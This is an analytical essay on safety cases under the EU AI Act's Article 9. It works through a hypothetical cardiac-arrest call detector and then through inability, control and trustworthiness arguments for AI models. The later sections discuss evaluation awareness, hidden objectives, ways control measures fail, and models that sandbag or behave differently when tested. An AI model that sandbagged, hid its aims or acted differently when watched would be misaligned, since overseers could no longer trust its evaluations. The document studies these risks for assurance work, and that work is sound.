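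Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model meets such a target from its operating record alone would take about 30 million years without a single such event. The developer therefore has to argue from things it can observe, such as the model's capabilities. A safety case does not need a numerical target, however. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for AI to use broad qualitative objectives. They add that an objective can also be a comparison, as when the maker of a self-driving car has to show that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver.

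In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) note that neither the AI Act nor any other major framework expresses acceptable risk as a quantity, whereas in aviation a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. Statistical software would then feed the AI system many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without needing access to the model's internals.

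This would take the choice of threshold away from the provider, and an outsider could repeat the test. But the software counts wrong outputs rather than injuries, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Somebody would still have to argue from the rate of wrong outputs to the harm people suffer. For the robot arm, that meant showing how often people enter the area and how badly the arm can hurt them.

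### Thresholds for fundamental rights

Injuries can be counted, but Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that effects on these rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic about quantifying them. For instance, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. Where a monetary value makes little sense, as with freedom of expression, one can still rank violations from low to very high. Courts do something similar when they decide which of two rights should prevail.

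A provider can rank leaking health records as worse than leaking job titles, but it can't work out from the ranking how many leaked job titles are as bad as one leaked health record. Multiplying ranks is misleading for the same reason. On the Spanish agency's scales, for example, an unlikely harm with an impact of 4 gets the same rating as a harm one step more likely with an impact of 2.

Gasiola and colleagues prefer to assess severity before probability, so that a serious violation does not seem minor just because it is rare. They find this order in the Act, which bans some practices regardless of how often they cause harm. Their argument is mainly about how the Act sorts systems into risk levels, but it applies equally well to a risk register.

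They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the method that makes its system look safest. One such method assigns zero probability to any harm that has not yet occurred, which rewards a provider for collecting little data. After 50 trials without a failure, it gives a risk of zero, although the results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

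Test results can help show that a risk of discrimination is acceptable, but the provider also needs a legal argument. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 5 percent of suitable men and 7 percent of suitable women. Among 50,000 suitable women, that makes 1,000 more wrongful rejections than there would be at the men's rate. The provider can measure this gap and set a limit for it before testing, as Article 9(8) requires for test metrics, but the measurement doesn't establish whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. Teichmann expects systematic discrimination to count as an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. On that view, the provider would have to show that the difference is lawful, for instance because the tool uses only criteria that the job requires and no equally good method would treat women better.

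## One system worked through: from risk register to argument

A worked example can show where a technical file stops short of an argument. The hypothetical system used here monitors calls to 112, the European emergency number, for descriptions of cardiac arrest. If it raises an alert, an ambulance leaves at top priority unless the dispatcher cancels it. If it doesn't, the dispatcher handles the call as usual and may still recognise an arrest.

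Such a system is high-risk under point 5(d) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives two close examples: software that classifies 112 calls by urgency and routes responders, and software that listens in and helps the call-taker spot life-threatening emergencies. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside this point.

### The register row and the test report

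The provider's risk register contains this row:

| Risk | Likelihood | Measure | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cardiac arrest | Low | Dispatcher reviews | Acceptable |

The file also contains a signed test report. The provider ran the system on recordings of 3,000 calls about genuine cardiac arrests, and it raised an alert in every one. The dispatch centres that will use it receive about 20,000 such calls a year. (All figures for this system are invented.)

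The hypothetical system's perfect test score is much better than any result in the published research. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports on real software at Copenhagen's emergency service. The software recognised 85.0 percent of 1,110 cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. At that rate, the software would miss 3,000 of 20,000 arrests. It dates from 2018, and a current model may do much better. This example uses a perfect score because it keeps the arithmetic simple and because it is the result most likely to make a reader stop asking questions.

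### The argument from the top down

To turn the file into an argument, the provider first needs a top-level claim that could prove false. "Residual risk acceptable" is too vague for that. The provider might instead claim that, of 20,000 cardiac arrests a year, at most 5 fail to get a top-priority ambulance. It would have to defend the number 5 separately.

The simplest argument for the claim is that an arrest goes without a top-priority ambulance only if the system misses it and the dispatcher then misses it too. The expected number of such arrests is therefore a product:

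20,000 calls × the system's miss rate × the share of its misses that dispatchers do not catch

If the miss rate is 0.1 percent, the system misses 20 arrests a year, and dispatchers have to catch at least 15 of them, or 75 percent. The whole tree then looks like this, with each node compared with the European Commission's text of Annex IV:

| Node | Content | Does Annex IV supply it? |
|---|---|---|
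| Context | Intended purpose, version, instructions for dispatchers | Yes, point 1 |
| Claim 1 (top level) | At most 5 of 20,000 arrests a year get no top-priority ambulance | Partly. Point 5 covers the judgement on residual risk but requires no figure |
| Argument for claim 1 | Both the system and the dispatcher have to miss the arrest, so the factors multiply | No |
| Claim 1.1 | There are at most 20,000 such calls a year | No |
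| Claim 1.2 | The system misses at most 0.1 percent of them | Partly. Point 3 requires the expected accuracy, but no margin of error |
| Argument for claim 1.2 | A clean test on 3,000 calls supports 0.1 percent if those calls resemble the calls in use | Partly. Point 2(g) covers the main characteristics of the test data, but not how they compare with use |
| Evidence for claim 1.2 | The signed test report | Yes, point 2(g) |
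| Claim 1.3 | Dispatchers catch at least 75 percent of the system's misses | Partly. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the oversight measures, but no catch rate |
| Evidence for claim 1.3 | A trial with dispatchers | No |

Annex IV fully supplies only two of the nine nodes, a description and a test result. It does not supply the multiplication or any evidence about the dispatchers, although a provider could include both in its description of the risk management system.

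The register would not prompt it to do so. On the Spanish agency's scales, a death would presumably have the highest impact, 5, and the lowest likelihood is 1. The rating would then be at least 5, whether dispatchers miss two arrests a year or ten. If the provider's limit is 4, no evidence about dispatchers can make the row acceptable, and if the limit is 5, the provider needs no such evidence once it has rated the likelihood 1.

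### What 3,000 successful tests show

The 0.1 percent in claim 1.2 comes from a short calculation. If the system misses a share *p* of all cardiac arrests, the chance that it recognises every one of *n* independent test calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

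*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, which allows up to 20 misses a year across 20,000 calls. The system may be perfect, but one that misses 20 arrests in an average year could also have passed the test. A single miss in the test would have raised the bound to about 32 misses a year. To support the top-level claim without any help from dispatchers, the provider would need a test on 12,000 calls with no misses.

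The bound also depends on the test calls being independent. If the provider had taken 1,000 calls and played each at three levels of background noise, it might have learned little more than from the originals alone. In the worst case, the bound would then be 0.3 percent, or 60 misses a year.

The report also covers only genuine arrests, so a system that raised an alert on every call would have passed the test too. The Copenhagen software raised false alerts on 2.6 percent of other calls. About one call in 150 there concerned a cardiac arrest, so 20,000 arrests correspond to about three million calls a year. At the Copenhagen rate, these would produce nearly 80,000 false alerts, about four for every real arrest. The provider must therefore also report how often the system raises false alerts, and this rate may affect how dispatchers behave.

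### Callers with a strong accent

Claim 1.2 holds only if the test calls resemble the calls in use. A reviewer looking for a defeater might ask who made the test calls. Suppose people with a strong accent made 150 of the 3,000 test calls (5 percent) but make 2,000 of the 20,000 calls a year in use (10 percent).

The bound for these callers alone is 3/150, or 2 percent. That allows up to 40 misses a year among them, twice the provider's bound of 20 for all callers together. The overall bound is therefore wrong, although every figure in the test report is correct.

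At 95 percent confidence, the upper bound for all callers together is 40 misses. Each test call with a strong accent stands for about 13 calls in use, and each of the others for about 6, so the worst case that the test does not rule out is that all the misses fall on callers with a strong accent. Adding the separate limit of 19 misses for the other callers would overstate the risk, because if both groups had miss rates at their separate limits, the chance of a clean test would be 5 percent of 5 percent, or 1 in 400.

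Once the provider knows about this problem, it can fix it with only 150 more recordings of callers with a strong accent. If the system recognises all of them, the overall bound will return to 20. The assurance for these callers will still be weaker than for others, with a bound of 1 percent instead of about 0.1 percent. To lower their bound to 0.1 percent, the provider would need 3,000 such recordings, all recognised, which is more than its customers receive in a year.

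Similar problems occur in practice. In Los Angeles, callers with limited English also made about 10 percent of the cardiac arrest calls (61 of 597) in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch. One examined the errors of a system already in use and linked the cases it missed to language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms, and callers who reported normal breathing. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere. The reviewers also found that studies gave incomplete information about which languages their data covered, so readers often could not have checked for this kind of mismatch.

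### How many misses would a dispatcher catch?

With 20 misses a year, a dispatcher who catches 90 percent leaves 2 uncaught, and one who catches half leaves 10. With 40 misses, the figures are 4 and 20. The top-level claim therefore holds at the higher catch rate and fails at the lower one. The register's only information about the catch rate is the phrase "dispatcher reviews".

Those words could describe very different jobs. If the dispatcher reviewed only the alerts, she would catch none of the arrests the software missed. In this system she handles every call, so she has a chance to catch them. But if the software also sorted a queue of waiting calls, as in another of the Commission's examples, she might recognise an arrest several minutes too late.

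The Copenhagen trial is the closest real test, but it doesn't give a catch rate because it didn't test what dispatchers do when the software misses an arrest. Blomberg and colleagues randomised only calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest, and showed the dispatcher the alert in about half of them. Still, a 90 percent catch rate looks optimistic, because dispatchers there recognised only 77.5 percent of all arrests. They would have to do better on the arrests the software missed than on arrests in general. But a caller who insists that the patient is breathing normally, or who struggles with the language, will often mislead the dispatcher as well as the software.

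The trial also reveals a defeater for the first step of the argument, since an arrest can be missed even when the system detects it. Dispatchers who saw a correct alert still failed to recognise 22 of 318 arrests, compared with 32 of 336 when the researchers hid the alert, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than four in five alerts were false, which gave dispatchers some reason to ignore them. In the hypothetical system a dispatcher can cancel an alert, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system. If dispatchers cancel 1 in 1,000 correct alerts, about 20 more arrests a year go without a top-priority ambulance.

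Research on other tasks gives a rough idea of how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians look for abnormalities in 750 images, once with AI and once without. When the AI missed a finding, the physicians followed it in 70 percent of cases and corrected it in 30 percent. Overall, they detected 88.5 percent of the abnormalities with the AI and 54.2 percent without it. Since they missed nearly half without help, the low catch rate may reflect difficult images as much as trust in the AI. The study also used still images, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the software.

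*EduPanel* (2026) avoids part of this problem because the researchers planted the errors themselves. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the planted errors and 40 percent of the false negatives among them. They caught larger errors more often. Even when they noticed an error, they seldom changed their own ratings.

| Share of misses the dispatcher catches | Left of 20 | Left of 40 |
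|---|---|---|
| 90 percent (assumed) | 2 | 4 |
| 75 percent (claim 1.3) | 5 | 10 |
| 50 percent (assumed) | 10 | 20 |
| 40 percent (false negatives in *EduPanel*) | 12 | 24 |
| 30 percent (Morisset and colleagues) | 14 | 28 |

Other studies point in the same direction, with some exceptions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5 percent of the images correctly, down from 82.3 percent, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8 percent correctly. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers found far more lesions with AI than without it, but none that the software had not flagged.

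However, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than from a colleague. People do not always defer to a machine, and how they work with it seems to matter a great deal.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the closest study in format. An AI assistant listened to 260 spoken consultations between family doctors and simulated patients. When its diagnosis was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 56 percent of cases if they could see it and 39 percent if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 39 percent means that doctors and software often make the same mistake independently.

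None of these studies measured how often dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest that software has missed, so the provider would have to run its own trial. Its test produced no misses to use, but it could play dispatchers recordings of genuine arrests with the alert suppressed, mixed in with ordinary calls. Dispatchers would have to recognise at least 83 out of 100 arrests to support a catch rate of 75 percent with 95 percent confidence. The trial might still overstate the catch rate in real use, because it would contain many misses, whereas real use would produce perhaps 20 in three million calls and most dispatchers would rarely or never encounter one.

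The provider could instead claim that dispatchers miss no more arrests with the system than without it. At the rate in Copenhagen, dispatchers working alone would miss about 4,500 of 20,000 arrests, so this standard would be far easier to meet. It would also require different evidence, because the provider would have to find out whether dispatchers who rely on the system overlook arrests they would otherwise have recognised, and whether the system helps them recognise more arrests than it causes them to miss.

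### What a diligent provider would have found anyway

The Act's own requirements would lead a diligent provider to several of these problems without a safety case.

A provider that follows Article 9(8) and sets a miss-rate limit of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence before testing has to work out how many calls to test, which is 3,000. It would also know that even if the test finds no misses, there could still be as many as 20 a year in use.

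Article 10 requires test data, like training data, to be relevant and sufficiently representative, as the law firm CMS summarises it. A good data team would therefore compare the test share of callers with a strong accent with their share in use, but a less careful team could easily overlook the mismatch, because the usual figures do not reveal it. Point 3 of Annex IV requires the accuracy for specific groups, and Article 15(3), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 15*, requires the provider to declare its accuracy levels. The results for callers with and without a strong accent differ only in their margins of error, since the measured accuracy is 100 percent for both groups.

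Article 15 should also prompt the provider to ask what happens when the system is not running. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems should be resilient to faults. In Copenhagen, the software processed only about three-quarters of the calls during the trial because the servers were too small. No test on recordings would have revealed this. If the hypothetical system had the same problem, dispatchers would handle 5,000 cardiac arrests a year without it, possibly after they had grown used to its help.

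Article 14 partly answers the question about dispatchers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks", and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Warnings seem to help with awareness. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of the participants who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. But noticing that a system sometimes errs is much easier than catching most of its errors. Article 14 does not set a catch rate or expressly require the provider to measure one. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions.

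A diligent provider might therefore have found the size of the test, the mix of callers, the downtime and the risk of automation bias, each under its own article. The argument connects them. It shows that the mismatch in the test data raises the share of the system's misses that dispatchers have to catch from 75 percent to 87.5 percent, or 35 of 40. The people responsible for the test data and for training dispatchers could each do a decent job without noticing this. The argument also shows that an accent may confuse the system and the dispatcher in the same call, so the catch rate could be lowest where most of the misses occur.

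Article 9(4) comes close to requiring such an analysis, because providers must consider the "effects and possible interaction" of the Act's requirements when they choose risk management measures. A provider that took this seriously might multiply the same three factors without calling the result a safety case. Conversely, a provider could draw the tree, write 0.1 percent and 75 percent into it, and never ask about accents, because the tree shows where that question belongs but somebody still has to think of it.

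### When data from use reopen a claim

The provider must also keep monitoring the system after sale and evaluate any new risks the data reveal, but Article 9 does not specify what result should make the provider change its mind.

With an argument in place, the provider can decide this in advance by setting a threshold for each of the safety performance indicators that Locherer and colleagues propose. For claim 1.2, the natural indicator is the number of missed arrests. The provider cannot count them from its own logs, because a missed arrest looks like any other call without an alert. It needs its customers' cooperation to match the calls with medical records, as the researchers in Copenhagen did with the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry.

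Suppose the provider checks after the first 10,000 cardiac arrests, or about six months. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, there would be 10 misses on average, and 16 or more would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The provider therefore sets the threshold at 16. The actual count is 18. The caller had a strong accent in 14 of these calls, and the dispatchers recognised 9 of the 18 arrests themselves.

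The provider now has to reopen three claims:

- Claim 1.2 no longer stands, because the measured miss rate is 0.18 percent. The breakdown points to the cause. The system missed 14 of about 1,000 arrests reported by callers with an accent, or 1.4 percent, which is within the 2 percent that the original test could not rule out. For other callers the miss rate was about 0.04 percent.
- Claim 1.3 is in doubt as well. Dispatchers caught half of the misses instead of three-quarters. A sample of 18 is small, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 74 percent and so just excludes the claimed rate.
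- The top-level claim is false. Nine arrests went without a top-priority ambulance in six months, when the limit was five in a year.

The register row, by contrast, could stay as it is. A miss rate of 0.18 percent is still "low", dispatchers still review the calls, and nobody had written down a threshold for unacceptable residual risk. A conscientious provider would react to nine missed arrests anyway, but it could not learn from the row which part of its reasoning had failed.

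If the provider retrains the system on more callers with an accent, the original test report describes an old version, and the provider has to test the new one before relying on claim 1.2 again. Lee, Kim and Chang warn that performance can decline even without an update, as dispatch protocols, terminology and the mix of cases change. The provider can track some of these changes, such as the share of callers with a strong accent, before they cause harm. If that share rose from 10 to 15 percent, the original test would allow up to 60 misses a year instead of 40.

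Data from use can also strengthen the argument. If the system went a full year without missing any of 20,000 arrests, and the provider had checked all of them against medical records, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to 3/20,000, or about 3 misses a year. As long as the system and its callers stayed the same, claim 1.2 would be enough to show that misses stay below the limit of 5. The provider would no longer have to show that dispatchers catch any of the misses, but would still have to show that dispatchers rarely cancel a correct alert.

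## Inability and control arguments, and whether Article 9 has room for them

The emergency-call software did harm when it failed at its job. A very capable AI model can also do harm when it succeeds, for instance by finding security flaws for an attacker. Researchers have developed several ways to argue that such a model is safe, and providers under the AI Act can use the same arguments to address more ordinary harms.

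### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) divides safety arguments into four types: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). The owner can also rely on a reliable security firm's word that the diamond is safe (deference).

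A hypothetical recruitment tool, which the Act would cover, illustrates how these arguments work. It uses a language model to score CVs, and the risk is that it gives lower scores to members of a religious minority.

An inability argument would be that the model cannot tell an applicant's religion from a CV. In the strict version that Clymer and colleagues describe, the model must be unable to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. A red team, thinking like an attacker, lists the ways the harm could come about. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that any model able to cause the harm would pass. Here the task is to pick out the minority's CVs. Suppose the provider uses 2,000 CVs, half of them from the minority, and the model sorts 51 percent correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error is about 2 points, so the test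 shows no such ability. The provider also trains the model on solved examples, in case it has an ability that ordinary questions do not bring out.

The argument still assumes that this training is good enough to reveal a hidden ability, that the model will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real users. Since every red team misses something, Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, for instance that the model fails even much easier versions of the task.

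In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that the measures around it prevent this. The recruitment provider might use software to delete schools, clubs and addresses from a CV before the model reads it. The argument holds only if nobody can steal the model and run it without the measures, and neither users nor the model can evade them. To test this, developers assume that any user or model they cannot vouch for will pursue the best strategy available. The argument fails if a model can find strategies that the red team cannot, or if it does work that people cannot easily check.

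Clymer and colleagues also put a number on such arguments. Suppose each attempt to cause harm succeeds with probability *s*, and the developer catches it with probability *c*. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and another attempt follows. If the developer shuts the system down at the first attempt it catches, the chance that harm comes first is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s*/(*s* + *c*)

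With invented values of 1 percent for *s* and 90 percent for *c*, this is 1/91, or about 1.1 percent. The developer multiplies this result by the probability that anyone makes an attempt. The formula treats attempts as independent, so it understates the risk if an attacker learns from each failure.

A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably will not. The recruitment provider would accept that the model can recognise an applicant's religion but claim that this does not affect the score. As evidence, it could change only the details that suggest religion in thousands of CVs and compare the scores. The provider also needs a reason to expect the same behaviour in use, where there may be rare inputs that no test included or conditions that differ from the tests. The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity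 to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling this out for advanced systems will take fundamental advances in research.

Deference means accepting an AI adviser's verdict. The adviser must judge safety at least as well as the people who would otherwise decide, and it must report its judgement honestly. Showing that it is honest takes a trustworthiness argument about the adviser, which has the same weak points as any other trustworthiness argument. People would most want to defer on questions they cannot check themselves, where they also have the least evidence that the adviser is right.

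Clymer and colleagues rate the arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they can give and how well they hold up for more powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Inability arguments are nearly ready to use and can be strong, but they scale badly because a system that could do half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, then to trustworthiness and eventually to deference. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect inability arguments to dominate only at first, and they warn that developers have no well-established methods for supporting the others.

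### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument in detail. Its main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. They get from this claim to a test result in five steps:

1. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, they describe risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI system helps a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, because a model that is no help there is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.
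3. They turn each risk model into proxy tasks. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
4. They set a threshold. The model must not raise people at one skill level to the performance of the next. If non-experts solve 10 percent of the exercises alone and apprentices solve 30 percent (invented figures), non-experts with the model must stay below 30 percent.
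5. They compare the model's results with the threshold and argue that the test brought out its full ability.

Each step replaces a broad claim with a narrower one, and the developer has to justify the replacement. A low score on the exercises shows little about what the model could do to real infrastructure unless the exercises predict success there. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting that link with expert opinion or experiments, and they list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, so an outsider should check the selection. Government hackers might have private data that helps them get better results from the model than the evaluators did, so the threshold should include a safety margin.

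The branch for novel attacks is much shorter. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues place three kinds of evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of such attacks: monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues criticise this sketch for having no argument between claim and evidence.

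The objection is sound, but there is a bigger problem. Even if the missing argument were written, the evidence could at best show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and stop it before it did too much damage. That is a weaker claim than "no risk", and it depends on premises about how fast attacks spread and how fast the developer reacts. Goemans and colleagues themselves name two defeaters, that harm could happen faster than the response and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. The branch is also closer to a control argument, since it depends on what the developer does rather than on what the model cannot do.

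### Why inability arguments expire

In 2024, developers could base their safety arguments mostly on what their models could not do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows how much this had changed by September 2026. Anthropic sorts models by capability thresholds, which resemble the tiers in the EU Code of Practice. It treats this model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For that risk, it no longer argues from inability and relies on safeguards, which it believes make the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible".

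For novel weapons, Anthropic still makes an inability argument. It judges that the model cannot replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need, because the model has few original ideas and makes mistakes that only experts catch. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", and some of the evidence gives reason for doubt. In one exercise, small teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', though five biologists are too few to support a firm conclusion. Anthropic had already said in June that the same judgement was "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

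The September model was more capable on cyber tasks than any model Anthropic had released before it. Its predecessor for general use, Fable 5, has safeguards that pass cyber requests to an older model, so it performs about as well as that model on such tasks. The developer could combine a control argument that the safeguards catch these requests with an inability argument for the older model that answers them.

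Tests can also stop being informative before a model becomes dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. But according to an updated review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

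METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A file under the AI Act could have the same weakness, since its conclusion that the residual risk is acceptable may be correct even if the reasons in the file do not support it.

### Models that behave differently in tests

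A low score supports an inability argument only if the model performed as well as it could. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were very unlikely to be capable of "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have underperformed in evaluations during experiments. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of sandbagging. Even when it isn't sandbagging, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests scores badly on questions about them. Anthropic therefore ran several of its weapons tests on an earlier version without that training, which still occasionally refused.

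Trustworthiness arguments are more vulnerable because they assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. The evidence on whether models can tell the two apart is mixed. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at telling the institute's own everyday coding sessions from simulated ones. But when asked, two Claude models could recognise tests of whether they would sabotage research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

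In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Readers therefore know that the audit results are less reliable than they look, but not in which direction they are off or by how much.

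Models can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was not.

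*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent with an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the two findings may agree. The author calls the results very tentative.

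*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes to measure such gaps and narrow the safety claim accordingly. A developer with only the 7 percent figure could then claim something about how the model behaves when it knows it is being benchmarked, but not about how it behaves for customers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, and connects this to the Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy and robustness.

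Short calculations like the one for the emergency-call software go wrong in this situation. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes models that respond to a feature which is rare in tests but common in use. Suppose the feature appears in 1 of 10,000 test inputs and 1 of 20 real ones, and the model always misbehaves when it appears (invented figures). The chance that 3,000 tests include no such input is

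(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74 percent

The developer would then probably see no failures in testing and calculate a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent, although the true rate in use is 5 percent. This can happen without deception. For example, if a developer tested a self-driving car mostly in good weather, the feature could be snow.

### What behavioural tests can establish

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that more or better tests of this kind cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. They call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

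Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple detectors that read a model's internal states caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to those internal states, which independent evaluators usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

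Their argument is convincing for hidden objectives, but they deliberately limit it to the most serious risks. They consider behavioural tests adequate for bias, robustness and similar properties, which are the ones that matter for most high-risk systems under the Act. The recruitment provider can measure whether scores change with religious details and has no particular reason to suspect that the model has a hidden objective. The provider still has to make the test resemble real use.

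Inability arguments are a harder case, since they also claim that something is absent. A demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Training the model on solved examples strengthens the evidence, because the testers then change the model instead of just questioning it, but Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet understand well when this method works.

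### Where the arguments fit in Article 9

Every argument except deference has a natural place among the three steps of Article 9(5) (design, control measures, information for deployers) or under Article 14 on human oversight:

| Argument | Claim about the recruitment tool | Place in the Act | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot tell an applicant's religion | Article 9(5)(a), design | A newer model that can |
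| Control by software | The model never sees the telltale details | Article 9(5)(a) or (b), design or control measures | The employer gives the tool access to full personnel files |
| Control by people | A recruiter reviews every low score and corrects unfair ones | Article 9(5)(b) and Article 14 | The recruiter agrees with the tool out of habit |
| Trustworthiness | The model recognises religion but does not use it | Article 9(5)(a), with the tests under Article 9(8) | Applicants or jobs unlike those in the tests |
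| Deference | A separate AI model finds the scores fair | None of its own | The reviewing model has the same bias |

The information for deployers under Article 9(5)(c) does not support a safety claim by itself, but the other arguments often depend on it. If the provider's control argument depends on the tool having no access to personnel files, the provider has to tell the employer not to connect them. In a deference argument, a provider could use an AI model's verdict as evidence, but it would still have to judge the residual risk itself, and Article 14 would still require human oversight.

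The two schemes correspond less closely than they appear to in the table, because the Act sorts measures by how a provider takes them, whereas Clymer and colleagues sort arguments by what makes them true. Software that deletes religious details is part of the tool's design, so a provider could list it under Article 9(5)(a) as eliminating the risk. For Clymer and colleagues it is a control measure, because the model could still recognise religion if the details got through. If an employer connects the personnel files, the control argument fails, but an inability argument would still hold if the model could not work out anyone's religion from them.

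Clymer and colleagues put inability first because developers will probably have to give up that argument first as models improve, whereas Article 9 puts design first because it sets an order of preference. Read literally, Article 9 may count against using a powerful model where a weaker one would do the job and could not cause the harm, although the Act does not mention this case.

Article 14 has room for control arguments that depend on people, but it leaves much of their content unspecified. For example, it requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" the system's output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act neither sets a standard for this nor specifies how to verify it. A provider could show recruiters a chart meant to show which words influenced a score and consider the requirement met, even if the chart did not reflect how the model reached the score.

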